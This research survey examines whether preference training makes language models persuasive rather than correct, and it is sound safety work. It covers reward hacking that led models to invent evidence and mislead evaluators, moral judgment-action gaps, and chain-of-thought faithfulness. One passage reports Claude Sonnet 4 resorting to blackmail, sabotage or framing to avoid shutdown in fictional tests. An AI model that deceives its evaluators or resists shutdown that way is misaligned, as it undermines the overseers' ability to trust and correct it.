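Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the substitute rewards. In the reading task, the models' arguments were often unconvincing because nothing rewarded improving them, and many evaluators said they were unsure. This suggests that the flawed training reward, more than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers persuasive.

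### How the wrong answers persuaded people

In one reading example, the model wrongly claimed that redirecting money to open-access journals would increase publishers' funds. Before RLHF, it gave a general argument about publishing costs. After RLHF, it supported the same answer with invented quotations, including one estimating that open access would add $16 billion a year to the US economy. The evaluator accepted the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

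The model invented evidence before RLHF too, but evaluators often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. Some of its earlier arguments also switched from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments stuck to one option, and their logical errors were harder to notice. This consistency, which usually improves an argument, removed a clue that the answer was wrong.

In programming, the wrong solutions became harder to read after RLHF, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one example, the program from before RLHF passed 58.1% of the official tests, but its clear structure let the evaluators see that it had missed a condition. The program from after RLHF passed only 32.6%, but it passed all three tests that the evaluators wrote. The model also made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as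 reading past the end of a list. So people can accept more wrong answers even when the presentation gets worse, if the answers pass the checks that people usually make.

The researchers then used a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, to look for signs of the problem inside the model. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%, at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared. On the RLHF model, the researchers tried many settings, but the probe did little better than guessing. A model trained to insert flaws on cue may represent the trigger or the flaw internally, while a model that has made a mistake may have no internal sign of it. Probes have done better at other tasks, such as detecting that a model has already settled on an answer.

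### What the model and the grader could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the reading experiment with the general reward, intending to build on it. The training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. Even the released model from before RLHF chose B for 88.5% of the questions.

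They traced this to the code, which cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's response, without any of the passage. A model that picks the same letter for every question and then argues for it is clearly rationalizing.

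Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, replacing Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to fit the longer text. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions, adding a warning not to trust quotations that a checker could not find in the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, although the appendix's description of the training curve gives a rise from 36% to 70%.

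The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun RLHF on this task, but in a December 2025 version of their critique they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The control run with the true reward also counts against that explanation. If that run used the same limits, its programs should have become misleading too, but evaluators became better calibrated about them.

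### The reply and the remaining disagreement

Wen's team replied in that earlier version of the critique. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check long documents, and that earlier studies of weak supervision used similar setups. They add that cutting long inputs is common in RL software, especially for developers who can't afford to train on long texts. They still consider the effect unintended because they never instructed, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people.

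The reply defends withholding the passage from the reward model better than it defends cutting the model's own input. Real raters do skip the source, and few people could read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. A table in the original paper's appendix also lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, so the paper partly disclosed this choice. But the human evaluators could search the passage, while the reward model had no access to it. Cutting the model's own input is harder to defend as a simulation of hurried raters, because a rater's lack of time doesn't prevent the model from reading. The paper presents its training as a standard pipeline, and a reader would not expect such a pipeline to hide the answer to most questions.

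Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three setups and ran no human study, so they did not measure whether people would accept more of the new model's wrong answers. They question the explanation for the original human results and how far those results apply to other training, but the results still stand as measurements of the models that Wen and colleagues trained.

It also doesn't show that the shortened passages caused the original result. In a further test, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new instructions but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as the training reward rising while accuracy falls. This contradicts their statement that missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, since the information was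 missing here too. The newer model or the new instructions must have made a difference.

Their definition of reward hacking also excludes a run in which the reward rises and accuracy stays at 50%, even if the model's arguments for wrong answers become much more convincing. Wen and colleagues reported something close to this, and only a test with people could rule it out.

### When neither the model nor the grader can check

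Suppose a question asks why a character left town, and the story explains this only near the end. The model has only the opening and guesses option B. The reward model has none of the story, so it can score the response only on how convincing the argument for B sounds. Training can then raise the reward by improving the argument, but it can't teach the model which option is right.

By Shapira and colleagues' formula, accuracy should then barely change, unless the correct option happens to sound more plausible. The reading experiments cover several combinations of what the model and the grader could check:

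| Reading experiment | Passage given to the model | Grader can check the answer | Accuracy | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, general reward | Opening only | No | About 52% → 50% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Wen, true reward | Probably the opening only | Yes | Rose | Rose much less |
| Chandna, full passages | All of it | Yes | 49% → 72% | Not measured |
| Chandna, shortened passages | Opening only | No | Near chance | Not measured |

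When neither the model nor the grader can check the answer, the main thing left for the model to learn is persuasion. Neither team tested a model that can read the whole passage with a grader that can't. That would be closer to a capable model producing work too long for people to check. Such a model could find the correct answer, but training would reward that answer only if it led to a more convincing argument.

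### Later evidence

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. Empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and misleading selections of true facts also became more common. These measures concern the wording of responses, so they don't show how often people accept wrong answers.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, come closer to answering this question. They followed two open models, Tülu 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (7 billion), through each stage of training. Three LLM judges decided whether answers were correct, first from the answer alone and then with the model's reasoning. The judges agreed moderately with a group of 19 students when both saw the reasoning.

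Both models were more accurate after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning on all four tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers divided each model's wrong answers on each test into those that the judges had first accepted and those they had first rejected, which gives 16 comparisons. In 14 of them, the judges caught a smaller share of the DPO model's wrong answers after seeing the reasoning, with an average drop of about four percentage points from the supervised fine-tuned model. The largest drop was for Tülu on school mathematics, among wrong answers that the judges had first accepted, where the share caught fell from 71.7% before DPO to 60.2% after it.

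After DPO, the responses seem to have become more convincing whether they were right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the more fluent wording hides errors, but the judges also accepted more of the correct answers they had first rejected, on every test and for both models. In the study's balanced score, this gain outweighed the loss on wrong answers for six of the eight combinations of model and test. The comparison also has a weakness that Wen and colleagues avoided. As a model learns to solve easier problems, its remaining mistakes come from harder ones, where a judge may miss them for reasons unrelated to wording.

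The same researchers tried rewriting finished solutions. Putting the reasoning into numbered steps, without changing its content, made the judges less accurate on school mathematics for all three models tested. Judges did better when the rewriting added information. For mathematics, it used other attempts at the same problem to point out possible errors, and for factual questions, it included a stronger model's corrections.

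Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people directly, with 25 participants for each type of explanation. High school graduates judged answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong, that they mostly couldn't solve themselves. The researchers conclude that explanations persuaded people whether or not the answer was correct. Their figures show a more uneven effect:

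| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | about 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | about 55% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75.0% | about 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | about 47% |

The last column comes from the study's accuracy figures. Full reasoning and one-sided arguments made people accept correct answers about 15 points more often. They raised acceptance of wrong answers by only two to five points, an increase that could be chance in a study this small. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. All the reasoning came from one trained model, so the study can't show what preference training contributed.

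Experiments on political persuasion have varied how chatbots are optimized, but political opinions can't be graded as right or wrong. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. They had chatbots choose the highest-scoring of at least 12 possible replies. For open models, this increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points. Across the study's 76,977 participants, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The selection method favored replies with more factual claims, which people may find convincing even when some are false.

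Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a model and had 835 people read the resulting texts. Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over an earlier version of the model. Adding a variant of DPO increased it by another 0.03, which was not statistically significant. But the DPO pairs came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. The test may also have been insensitive, since GPT-4's arguments changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did.

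## Moral reasoning: justifications compared with choices

Most moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so researchers can't score a model's choices before and after training as they would in mathematics. They can still check whether a model's justification fits its choice, and whether the model does what it says is right. Several studies published in 2026 found mismatches, and one attributes them to alignment training, which includes preference training. Comparisons between training stages suggest that post-training matters, but that its preference stage accounts for little of the mismatch.

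### Grading the justifications

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about six classic dilemmas. In one of them, Heinz's wife is dying, and a druggist charges ten times what it costs to make the only drug that might save her. Heinz can raise just half the price. Should he steal the drug?

LLM judges graded the justifications on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale, which runs from avoiding punishment (Stage 1) through obeying the law (Stage 4) to social contracts and universal principles (Stages 5 and 6). About half of people's responses fall at Stage 4, and about 20% at the top two stages. Of the models' responses, 86% fell at the top two. Asking the models to reason step by step or answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

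Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often paired this kind of language with choices that the researchers coded as lower-stage. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling" and propose that alignment training teaches models to sound like mature moral reasoners without tying the language to their choices.

The coding is open to question, because Kohlberg's stages grade reasons and not choices. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* notes that Kohlberg assigned stages by classifying people's justifications, without looking at the pattern of their judgments. Either choice in the Heinz dilemma can fit any stage:

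| | Heinz should steal the drug | Heinz should not steal it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stage 4** | His wife will benefit, but he must also accept the punishment | The law forbids stealing |
| **Stage 5** | Everyone has a right to choose life, whatever the law says | The druggist has a right to fair compensation |

Kasat and colleagues treat breaking the rule as the principled choice, which should go with high-stage reasons. Under that coding, a model looks inconsistent if its output cites the druggist's rights as the reason Heinz should not steal, even though that reason supports the choice.

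The models' choices depended mainly on the dilemma. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley problem, and nearly all followed the rule in a dilemma about whether a doctor should tell the truth. Justifications and choices were clearly associated overall, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 (0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means one fully determines the other).

### Whether alignment training is the cause

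A direct test of the claim would compare the same model before and after training. Kasat and colleagues instead compared general-purpose models with models tuned for coding or reasoning, and all 13 had already gone through post-training. The type of training had no significant effect on the stage of the justifications (*p* = 0.065). This result doesn't rule out an effect, but it gives the claim little support.

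They also use a coding model, Qwen3-30B Coder, as a partial control, reasoning that it had less training on moral topics. It used a narrower moral vocabulary. They add that its stage scores were lower, but their averages don't clearly show this. The coding model averaged 5.33, while Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of similar size, averaged 5.00, the lowest of the 13 models.

Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They also point out that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what RLHF rewards, so a high score may show only that the scale and the training favor the same language. That language could also come from pretraining, since published discussions of these dilemmas contain many arguments about rights and principles.

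### The same gap in people

People don't always do what they judge to be right either. *Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* describes an experiment in which 57% of participants did not help a person in distress, although 72% said in a later interview that helping was right. So at least 29% didn't help but later said that helping was right. People at higher Kohlberg stages helped more often. The article suggests that those who didn't help may instead have judged at the time that they shouldn't.

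Judgments and choices can also depend on different things. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people read 24 dilemmas and said either whether an action was acceptable or whether they would do it. Their relationship to the potential victim affected what they said they would do more than what they found acceptable. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared self-reported values with choices and found weak correlations in people (0.4) and language models (0.3).

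A mismatch between a language model's reasons and its choices therefore does not by itself show that training separated the two. The size of the mismatch under controlled conditions and the point in training when it appears also matter.

### Acting against a stated judgment

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured both justifications and choices. In one scenario, Dana enters the average wait for a hospital's emergency room, which is 38 minutes. The state pays a bonus for waits under 30 minutes, and the bonus funds three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can enter 38, enter 29 after adjusting some hours recorded by hand, or ask for an extension.

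The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct answered two separate requests about this scenario. In one, it read about Dana in the third person, reasoned about the options and consistently said Dana should choose the honest figure. In the other, it played Dana and had to reply with a single letter, and it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

The study used 248 scenarios, half written by Claude and half by GPT, with several kinds of pressure, such as loyalty to a group or a tempting shortcut. Each scenario had a second version with the same options but no incentive to break the rule. In another control, the operator instructed the model to break the rule, which showed how large a gap the test could detect.

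Reblitz-Richardson then kept the 136 scenarios in which Olmo 3 had a stable judgment and took the violating action often enough to show that the pressure worked. In 19% of these, most of the model's actions broke a rule it had judged it should keep. The rate was 10% without the incentive and 58% when the operator ordered the violation. The 19% covers only scenarios selected on the model's own behavior, so it doesn't mean that Olmo 3 acts against its judgment in a fifth of all moral situations.

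A finer measure uses the probability that the model gives to the violating option. The effect of pressure is

$$E = (p_{\text{act}} - p_{\text{judge}}) - (p'_{\text{act}} - p'_{\text{judge}}),$$

where *p*′ stands for the same probability in the twin without the incentive.

| Probability of the violating option | Acting | Judging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the incentive | 44% | 26% | 18 points |
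| Without it | 28% | 16% | 12 points |

The incentive added 5.4 points before rounding, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 8.6. Most of the difference existed without any incentive, probably in part because the model reasoned before judging but acted immediately. When Reblitz-Richardson had the model give its judgment as a single letter too, the difference under pressure on the same scenarios fell from 18 points to 8.4, of which the incentive accounted for 3.0. More than half of the original difference seems to come from comparing a judgment made after reasoning with a choice made without it.

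Unstable judgments do not seem to explain the gap. Rewording the question changed Olmo 3's preferred option in 30% of scenarios, but the incentive had a larger effect, 7.9 points, in the 67 scenarios where all four wordings led to the same judgment. If instability had produced the gap, the effect should have been smaller in those scenarios.

### Which stage of training matters

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test on versions of Olmo 3 Instruct saved after each stage of post-training. These comparisons used single-letter answers for both judgment and action, and 586 scenarios that had not been selected on any model's behavior. After supervised fine-tuning, the incentive already added 1.5 points to the gap. Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, showed no detectable effect at that stage (−0.3 points). Later stages had these effects:

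| Training step | Change in the gap without an incentive | Change in the amount the incentive adds |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, DPO | +1.1 points | −0.1 points |
| Olmo 3, reinforcement learning | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Tülu 3, DPO | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Tülu 3, reinforcement learning | −0.4 | −0.1 |

DPO did not make Olmo 3 more responsive to pressure. It may have made Tülu 3 very slightly more responsive, but the final model still showed no detectable effect. DPO did make both models a little more likely to choose the violating option as actors than as judges, even with nothing to gain. So preference training can increase the difference between judgment and action, by a point or two in these tests.

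The clearest difference was between two post-training recipes. Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 started from the same pretrained weights, but the incentive added 2.8 points to Llama 3.1 Instruct's gap and only 0.1 to Tülu 3's. Something in post-training must therefore explain the difference. Tülu 3 lacked the gap from its first stage onward, so the preference stage can't have removed it. The recipes differ in data, methods and prompt format, and the study doesn't show which of these matters.

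The incentive had no detectable effect on Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-OSS-20B across all the scenarios, although GPT-OSS-20B had to answer without its usual reasoning. Every model shifted by at least 50 points when the operator ordered a violation, so the test could have detected a large effect in any of them.

### Whether reasoning first changes the choice

If moral reasoning only justified a choice the model had already made, asking for the reasoning first should not change the choice. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by asking the two models with a gap to think about the stakes before acting. For comparison, the models also restated the situation without evaluating it, under the same length limit.

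Reasoning lowered the probability of the violating option by 7.7 points for Olmo 3 and 35 points for Llama 3.1, relative to the restatement. The two figures are not comparable, since Olmo 3 finished its reasoning within the limit in only 8% of runs and Llama 3.1 in 90%. Reasoning also reduced violations by about the same proportion when there was no incentive. For Olmo 3, adding one sentence to the restatement to name the relevant norm produced about a third of reasoning's effect.

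In nearly all these scenarios, the rule also protected people, so the model might have been responding to either the rule or the harm. Another 264 scenarios separated the two by making written approval so slow that waiting for it would let an absent third party suffer a loss, while openly skipping it would prevent the loss. Reasoning made all three models tested less likely to protect the third party, so moral reasoning can change a model's choice without necessarily improving it. GPT-OSS-20B skipped the approval in 54% of scenarios without reasoning and in 25% with it. Llama 3.1 shifted mostly toward contacting the approver, which followed the rule but came too late to prevent the loss.

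In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) found that reasoning made models' advice less consistent with the values they had stated. The researchers first had the models choose which of ten basic values, such as security and achievement, a person asking for advice should be encouraged to follow. The models then wrote the advice, either directly or after four steps of reasoning. An LLM judge identified the values in the advice, and the researchers scored how well these matched the stated values, with 1 being a perfect match.

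| Model | Match without reasoning | Match with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Random labels would score about 0.30. The two studies don't directly conflict, because they measure different things. Rakshit and colleagues count a value that the advice doesn't mention as neutral, so advice that focuses on two important values scores worse than advice that touches on every value the model had endorsed. If reasoning makes advice more focused, the score will fall even if the model's principles stay the same. They also didn't compare the reasoning with other text of the same length, so its moral content may not be what caused the drop.

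### The same verdict for different reasons

Even when a model's verdict matches a person's, their reasons may differ. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral cases across five areas. In three of these areas (everyday wrongs, duties and justice), both groups also chose their reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict in 88–89% of cases.

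In one case, the question "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" is met with the excuse "No because I stole this car." All three people and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the cases about duties, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the three leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%). People also cited promise-keeping more often than the models did.

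Different reasons can lead to different verdicts when the facts change. If the driver had borrowed the car, the excuse would still be irrelevant, but the driver would not have committed theft.

People also disagreed with each other about reasons, and this accounts for much of the apparent distance between people and models:

| Agreement on reasons | Between people | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|
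| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duties | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| Status of an excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 |
| Reason in justice cases | 0.727 | 0.648 |

The models' reasons differed from people's reasons only somewhat more than people's reasons differed from each other. Only five people took part, all from a similar Central European background, and three of them responded to each case. The study compared finished models, so the difference could come from pretraining, post-training or the list of options. A reason chosen from a list also doesn't show what produced the verdict.

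### Which advice people choose

Preference training depends on what people choose, so it matters whether they respond more to a recommendation or to the reasons for it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for work. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma, and participants picked the one they would want to ask.

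| Advisor | Decision favored by the person's values | Reasons based on those values | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons only | No | Yes | 40% |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Decision only | Yes | No | 29% |

Park and colleagues conclude that people seeking advice preferred an advisor that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision, perhaps because they wanted to consider an alternative. A simpler possible explanation is that people chose an advisor by its recommendation alone. Two of the three advisors always recommended the same decision, and together they received 60% of the choices, split almost evenly, as would be expected if people also favored the decision their questionnaire predicted 60% of the time. Between those two advisors, sharing the person's reasons made no significant difference. The study inferred from people's values which decision they favored, and it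 had no fourth advisor that differed from them in both reasons and decision, so it can't separate these explanations.

Preferences changed when participants chose advisors for new tasks without seeing the replies first. The advisor that shared both decision and reasons gained 12.9 points relative to the one that shared only reasons, although neither was then clearly ahead. Participants also became more reluctant to use any advisor as its role grew. They declined all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about drafting a message and 38% about letting the advisor act for them. Ratings of written advice may therefore be a poor guide to which model someone would trust to act.

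### Training on ethical reasons

Training on reasons can also change what a model does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional tests. In these tests, the model could further its goal or avoid being shut down through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. In some responses, it acknowledged that an action could be considered blackmail and went ahead anyway.

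The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions, such as being open about uncertainty and avoiding deception, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant resisted in these examples too, but it more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

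Since the assistant behaved well in both datasets, the difference probably came from what it wrote about its choice. A change in the stated reasons led to a change in conduct, which is the opposite of decoupling. The instructions may also have improved the examples in other ways, so the reasons may not explain the whole effect.

In a third dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave careful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The assistant itself faced no temptations. This dataset worked as well as the larger set of temptation examples, with about 1/28 as much text, and gave the best overall result on a broader audit of misbehavior. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to better fit the constitution, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, so advice on ethical topics was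 not enough without good reasoning.

These were mostly supervised experiments, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. They also tried selecting training examples by their scores from the reward model that Anthropic then used for RLHF. The resulting model misbehaved more than the one trained on examples that an LLM judge had checked for good conduct. The researchers think this happened because the reward model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an assistant should behave in such situations.

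## Testing from outputs whether the reasoning drives the answer

Training on ethical reasons changed what Claude did as well as what it wrote, but other training may change only the writing. To tell the difference, a developer can compare the model's responses before and after training, checking first the answers, then how convincing the rationales are, and then whether the steps are valid. The developer can also edit the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it.

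### Comparing the answers

Suppose a developer asks a model the same 1,000 questions before and after preference training. The model gets 620 right before and 625 right after. The totals hide most of what happened:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 575 | 45 |
| **Wrong before** | 50 | 330 |

Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, but 95 answers switched between right and wrong. More may have changed among the 330 questions the model got wrong both times, since one wrong answer can replace another. The developer therefore has to compare the answers themselves, not only whether each one was right.

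Some of these changes may be chance, because a model can give a different answer when asked the same question again. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that, for all but one of the closed models tested, reordering the options in a multiple-choice question changed the answer about as often as repeating the question unchanged. Running the old model twice would similarly show how many answers change without training. If those two runs also differ on about 95 questions, comparing the old and new models gives no evidence that training changed any answers.

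The rise from 620 to 625 could also be chance. If each of the 95 changes were equally likely to be an improvement or a new mistake, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 45 would occur about 68% of the time.

With several runs per question, the developer can also check whether the same questions keep changing. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which studied the effect of adding irrelevant text to prompts, randomly split its data in half and correlated each question's change in one half with its change in the other. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90, depending on the model and the test. A correlation near zero would mean the changes were mostly noise.

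### Comparing rationales that reach the same answer

The next step uses only questions on which the old and new answers match. Raters see both rationales in random order, without knowing which came from the trained model, and choose the better one. Suppose they choose the new one in 70% of pairs. An editor then rewrites both rationales in the same plain style, keeping every claim and step, and a fresh group of raters chooses again. If they choose the new rationale only about half the time, the first group was responding to presentation, but if they still choose it 70% of the time, the difference lies in the content.

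The editor must not correct any errors in the reasoning. If the old rationale divides *x*² = 5*x* by *x* and the editor replaces this with factoring, the edit removes a real difference and the developer will wrongly attribute the preference to style. Hiding the original question from the editor makes such corrections less likely. The test also needs enough pairs, because with only 100, a result of 50% is compatible with a true preference anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

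A preference that vanishes doesn't prove that the two rationales are equally sound, because raters may not notice an invalid step in either style. Experts therefore go through the rewritten versions and mark each step that is false or doesn't follow. Using the rewritten versions keeps a confident tone from influencing the experts as well. Together, the two results suggest what changed:

| Preference after rewriting | Invalid steps after training | Likely change |
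|---|---|---|
| Gone | As common as before | Better presentation only |
| Gone | Less common | Sounder reasoning that raters didn't notice |
| Remains | Less common | Sounder reasoning that raters noticed |
| Remains | As common or more common | More persuasive content, such as invented evidence |

The last row describes the invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, which would survive any change of style.

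Experts' marks measure the correctness of a chain of thought rather than its faithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) points out that a chain of thought with an error can accurately record how the model went wrong, and that a model can write an error-free one as a rationalization.

### Editing the reasoning

To find out whether an answer depends on the chain of thought before it, researchers can change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways with a 175-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF. Each result supports only a limited conclusion:

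| Change to the reasoning | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | The model didn't need the missing steps | The missing steps affected the answer |
| Insert a mistake | The model ignored the mistake or corrected it | The model relied on the edited step |
| Paraphrase it | The exact wording didn't matter | The wording mattered, or the paraphrase lost some content |
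| Replace it with filler, such as rows of dots | The model didn't need the written content | The content mattered, or the filler confused the model |

None of these results shows that the reasoning was sound, because a model can depend heavily on a bad argument. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) adds that asking for an answer without reasoning may change how the model handles the question, so a different answer doesn't always mean the missing steps mattered.

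Lanham and colleagues used eight multiple-choice tests and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. They cut each chain after every sentence, asked for an answer, and counted how often it matched the answer after the full chain. They plotted the match rate against the share of the reasoning the model had seen, and used the area above the curve as a score. A score of 0 means the answer was the same wherever they cut, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the later steps. They scored the inserted mistakes the same way, letting the model continue its reasoning from the mistake.

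| Test | Score: cut short | Score: mistake inserted | Accuracy without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

On AQuA, the full reasoning changed the answer in more than 60% of cases. In one example, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%. On ARC Easy, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time.

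Reasoning can drive a model's answers without making them much more accurate. The answers depended more on the reasoning in LogiQA than in any other test except AQuA, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only one point.

Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly changed accuracy, even though the paraphrasing model never saw the question. This counts against the idea that the wording carried hidden information. Replacing the reasoning with filler didn't raise accuracy above the level without reasoning, so the extra computation alone didn't explain the gains. Later models may behave differently, so a developer would have to repeat both tests on them.

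Lanham and colleagues reported averages for whole tests. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapted three of their tests to score each response separately. These separate scores are needed to compare results question by question before and after training.

### When the model doesn't need its reasoning

A model may ignore its written reasoning because it can answer the question without it. If someone changes "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs" to "12 ÷ 3 = 5 packs" in the pen problem, a capable model may still write £8. If it does, the written step didn't control the answer, but the original step may still be a true account of how the model works, because the model may do the same division internally.

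Lanham and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. On seven of their eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, reasoning changed answers less often when the model was larger or the sums were easier.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied the effect of difficulty in more detail. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table gives the share of continuations that followed the mistake to a wrong answer:

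| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's own accuracy on the three tests was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed mistakes more often on the tests where it was less accurate.

The researchers also used different kinds of mistakes, changing numbers in GSM8K but inserting false claims in the other two tests. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of mistake, they inserted false claims into GSM8K solutions, and Gemma followed only 6.5% of them. When they changed numbers in a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, it followed 64.5%. Difficulty seems to matter much more than the kind of mistake.

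The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Two people checked the automatic labels in a random sample and put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the labels. The checkers' rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

When a model's answer stays the same despite a mistake inserted into its reasoning, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have used its reasoning to correct the mistake, for example by writing "wait, the problem says 3, not 7", or it may have ignored the mistake and carried on. Jia and Mu used an LLM judge to tell these cases apart, but the share it labeled as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also describes cases in which a model made its own error in the written steps and later fixed it without mentioning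 it.

If preference training makes a model better at mathematics, mistakes inserted into its reasoning will probably change fewer of its answers, even if its rationales are as faithful as before. A fairer comparison of the model before and after training would use questions that both versions get wrong when they answer without reasoning.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tried to count silent corrections separately from open ones. They inserted flawed reasoning that argued for a different answer from the one the model's own reasoning had supported, on 7,186 problems. They counted a model as faithful on a problem if it met three conditions:

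- its original response supported the same answer throughout
- its response to the flawed reasoning either stuck with one answer or explained why it switched
- the flawed reasoning changed the model's later reasoning or its final answer

Twelve open reasoning models failed this test 49.7% of the time, mostly because they switched answers without explanation. They passed least often in code (24%) and mathematics (28%), and most often in law (70%). In mathematics, a model that can solve the problem has good reason to abandon a flawed argument, so the failure there is abandoning it without acknowledgment.

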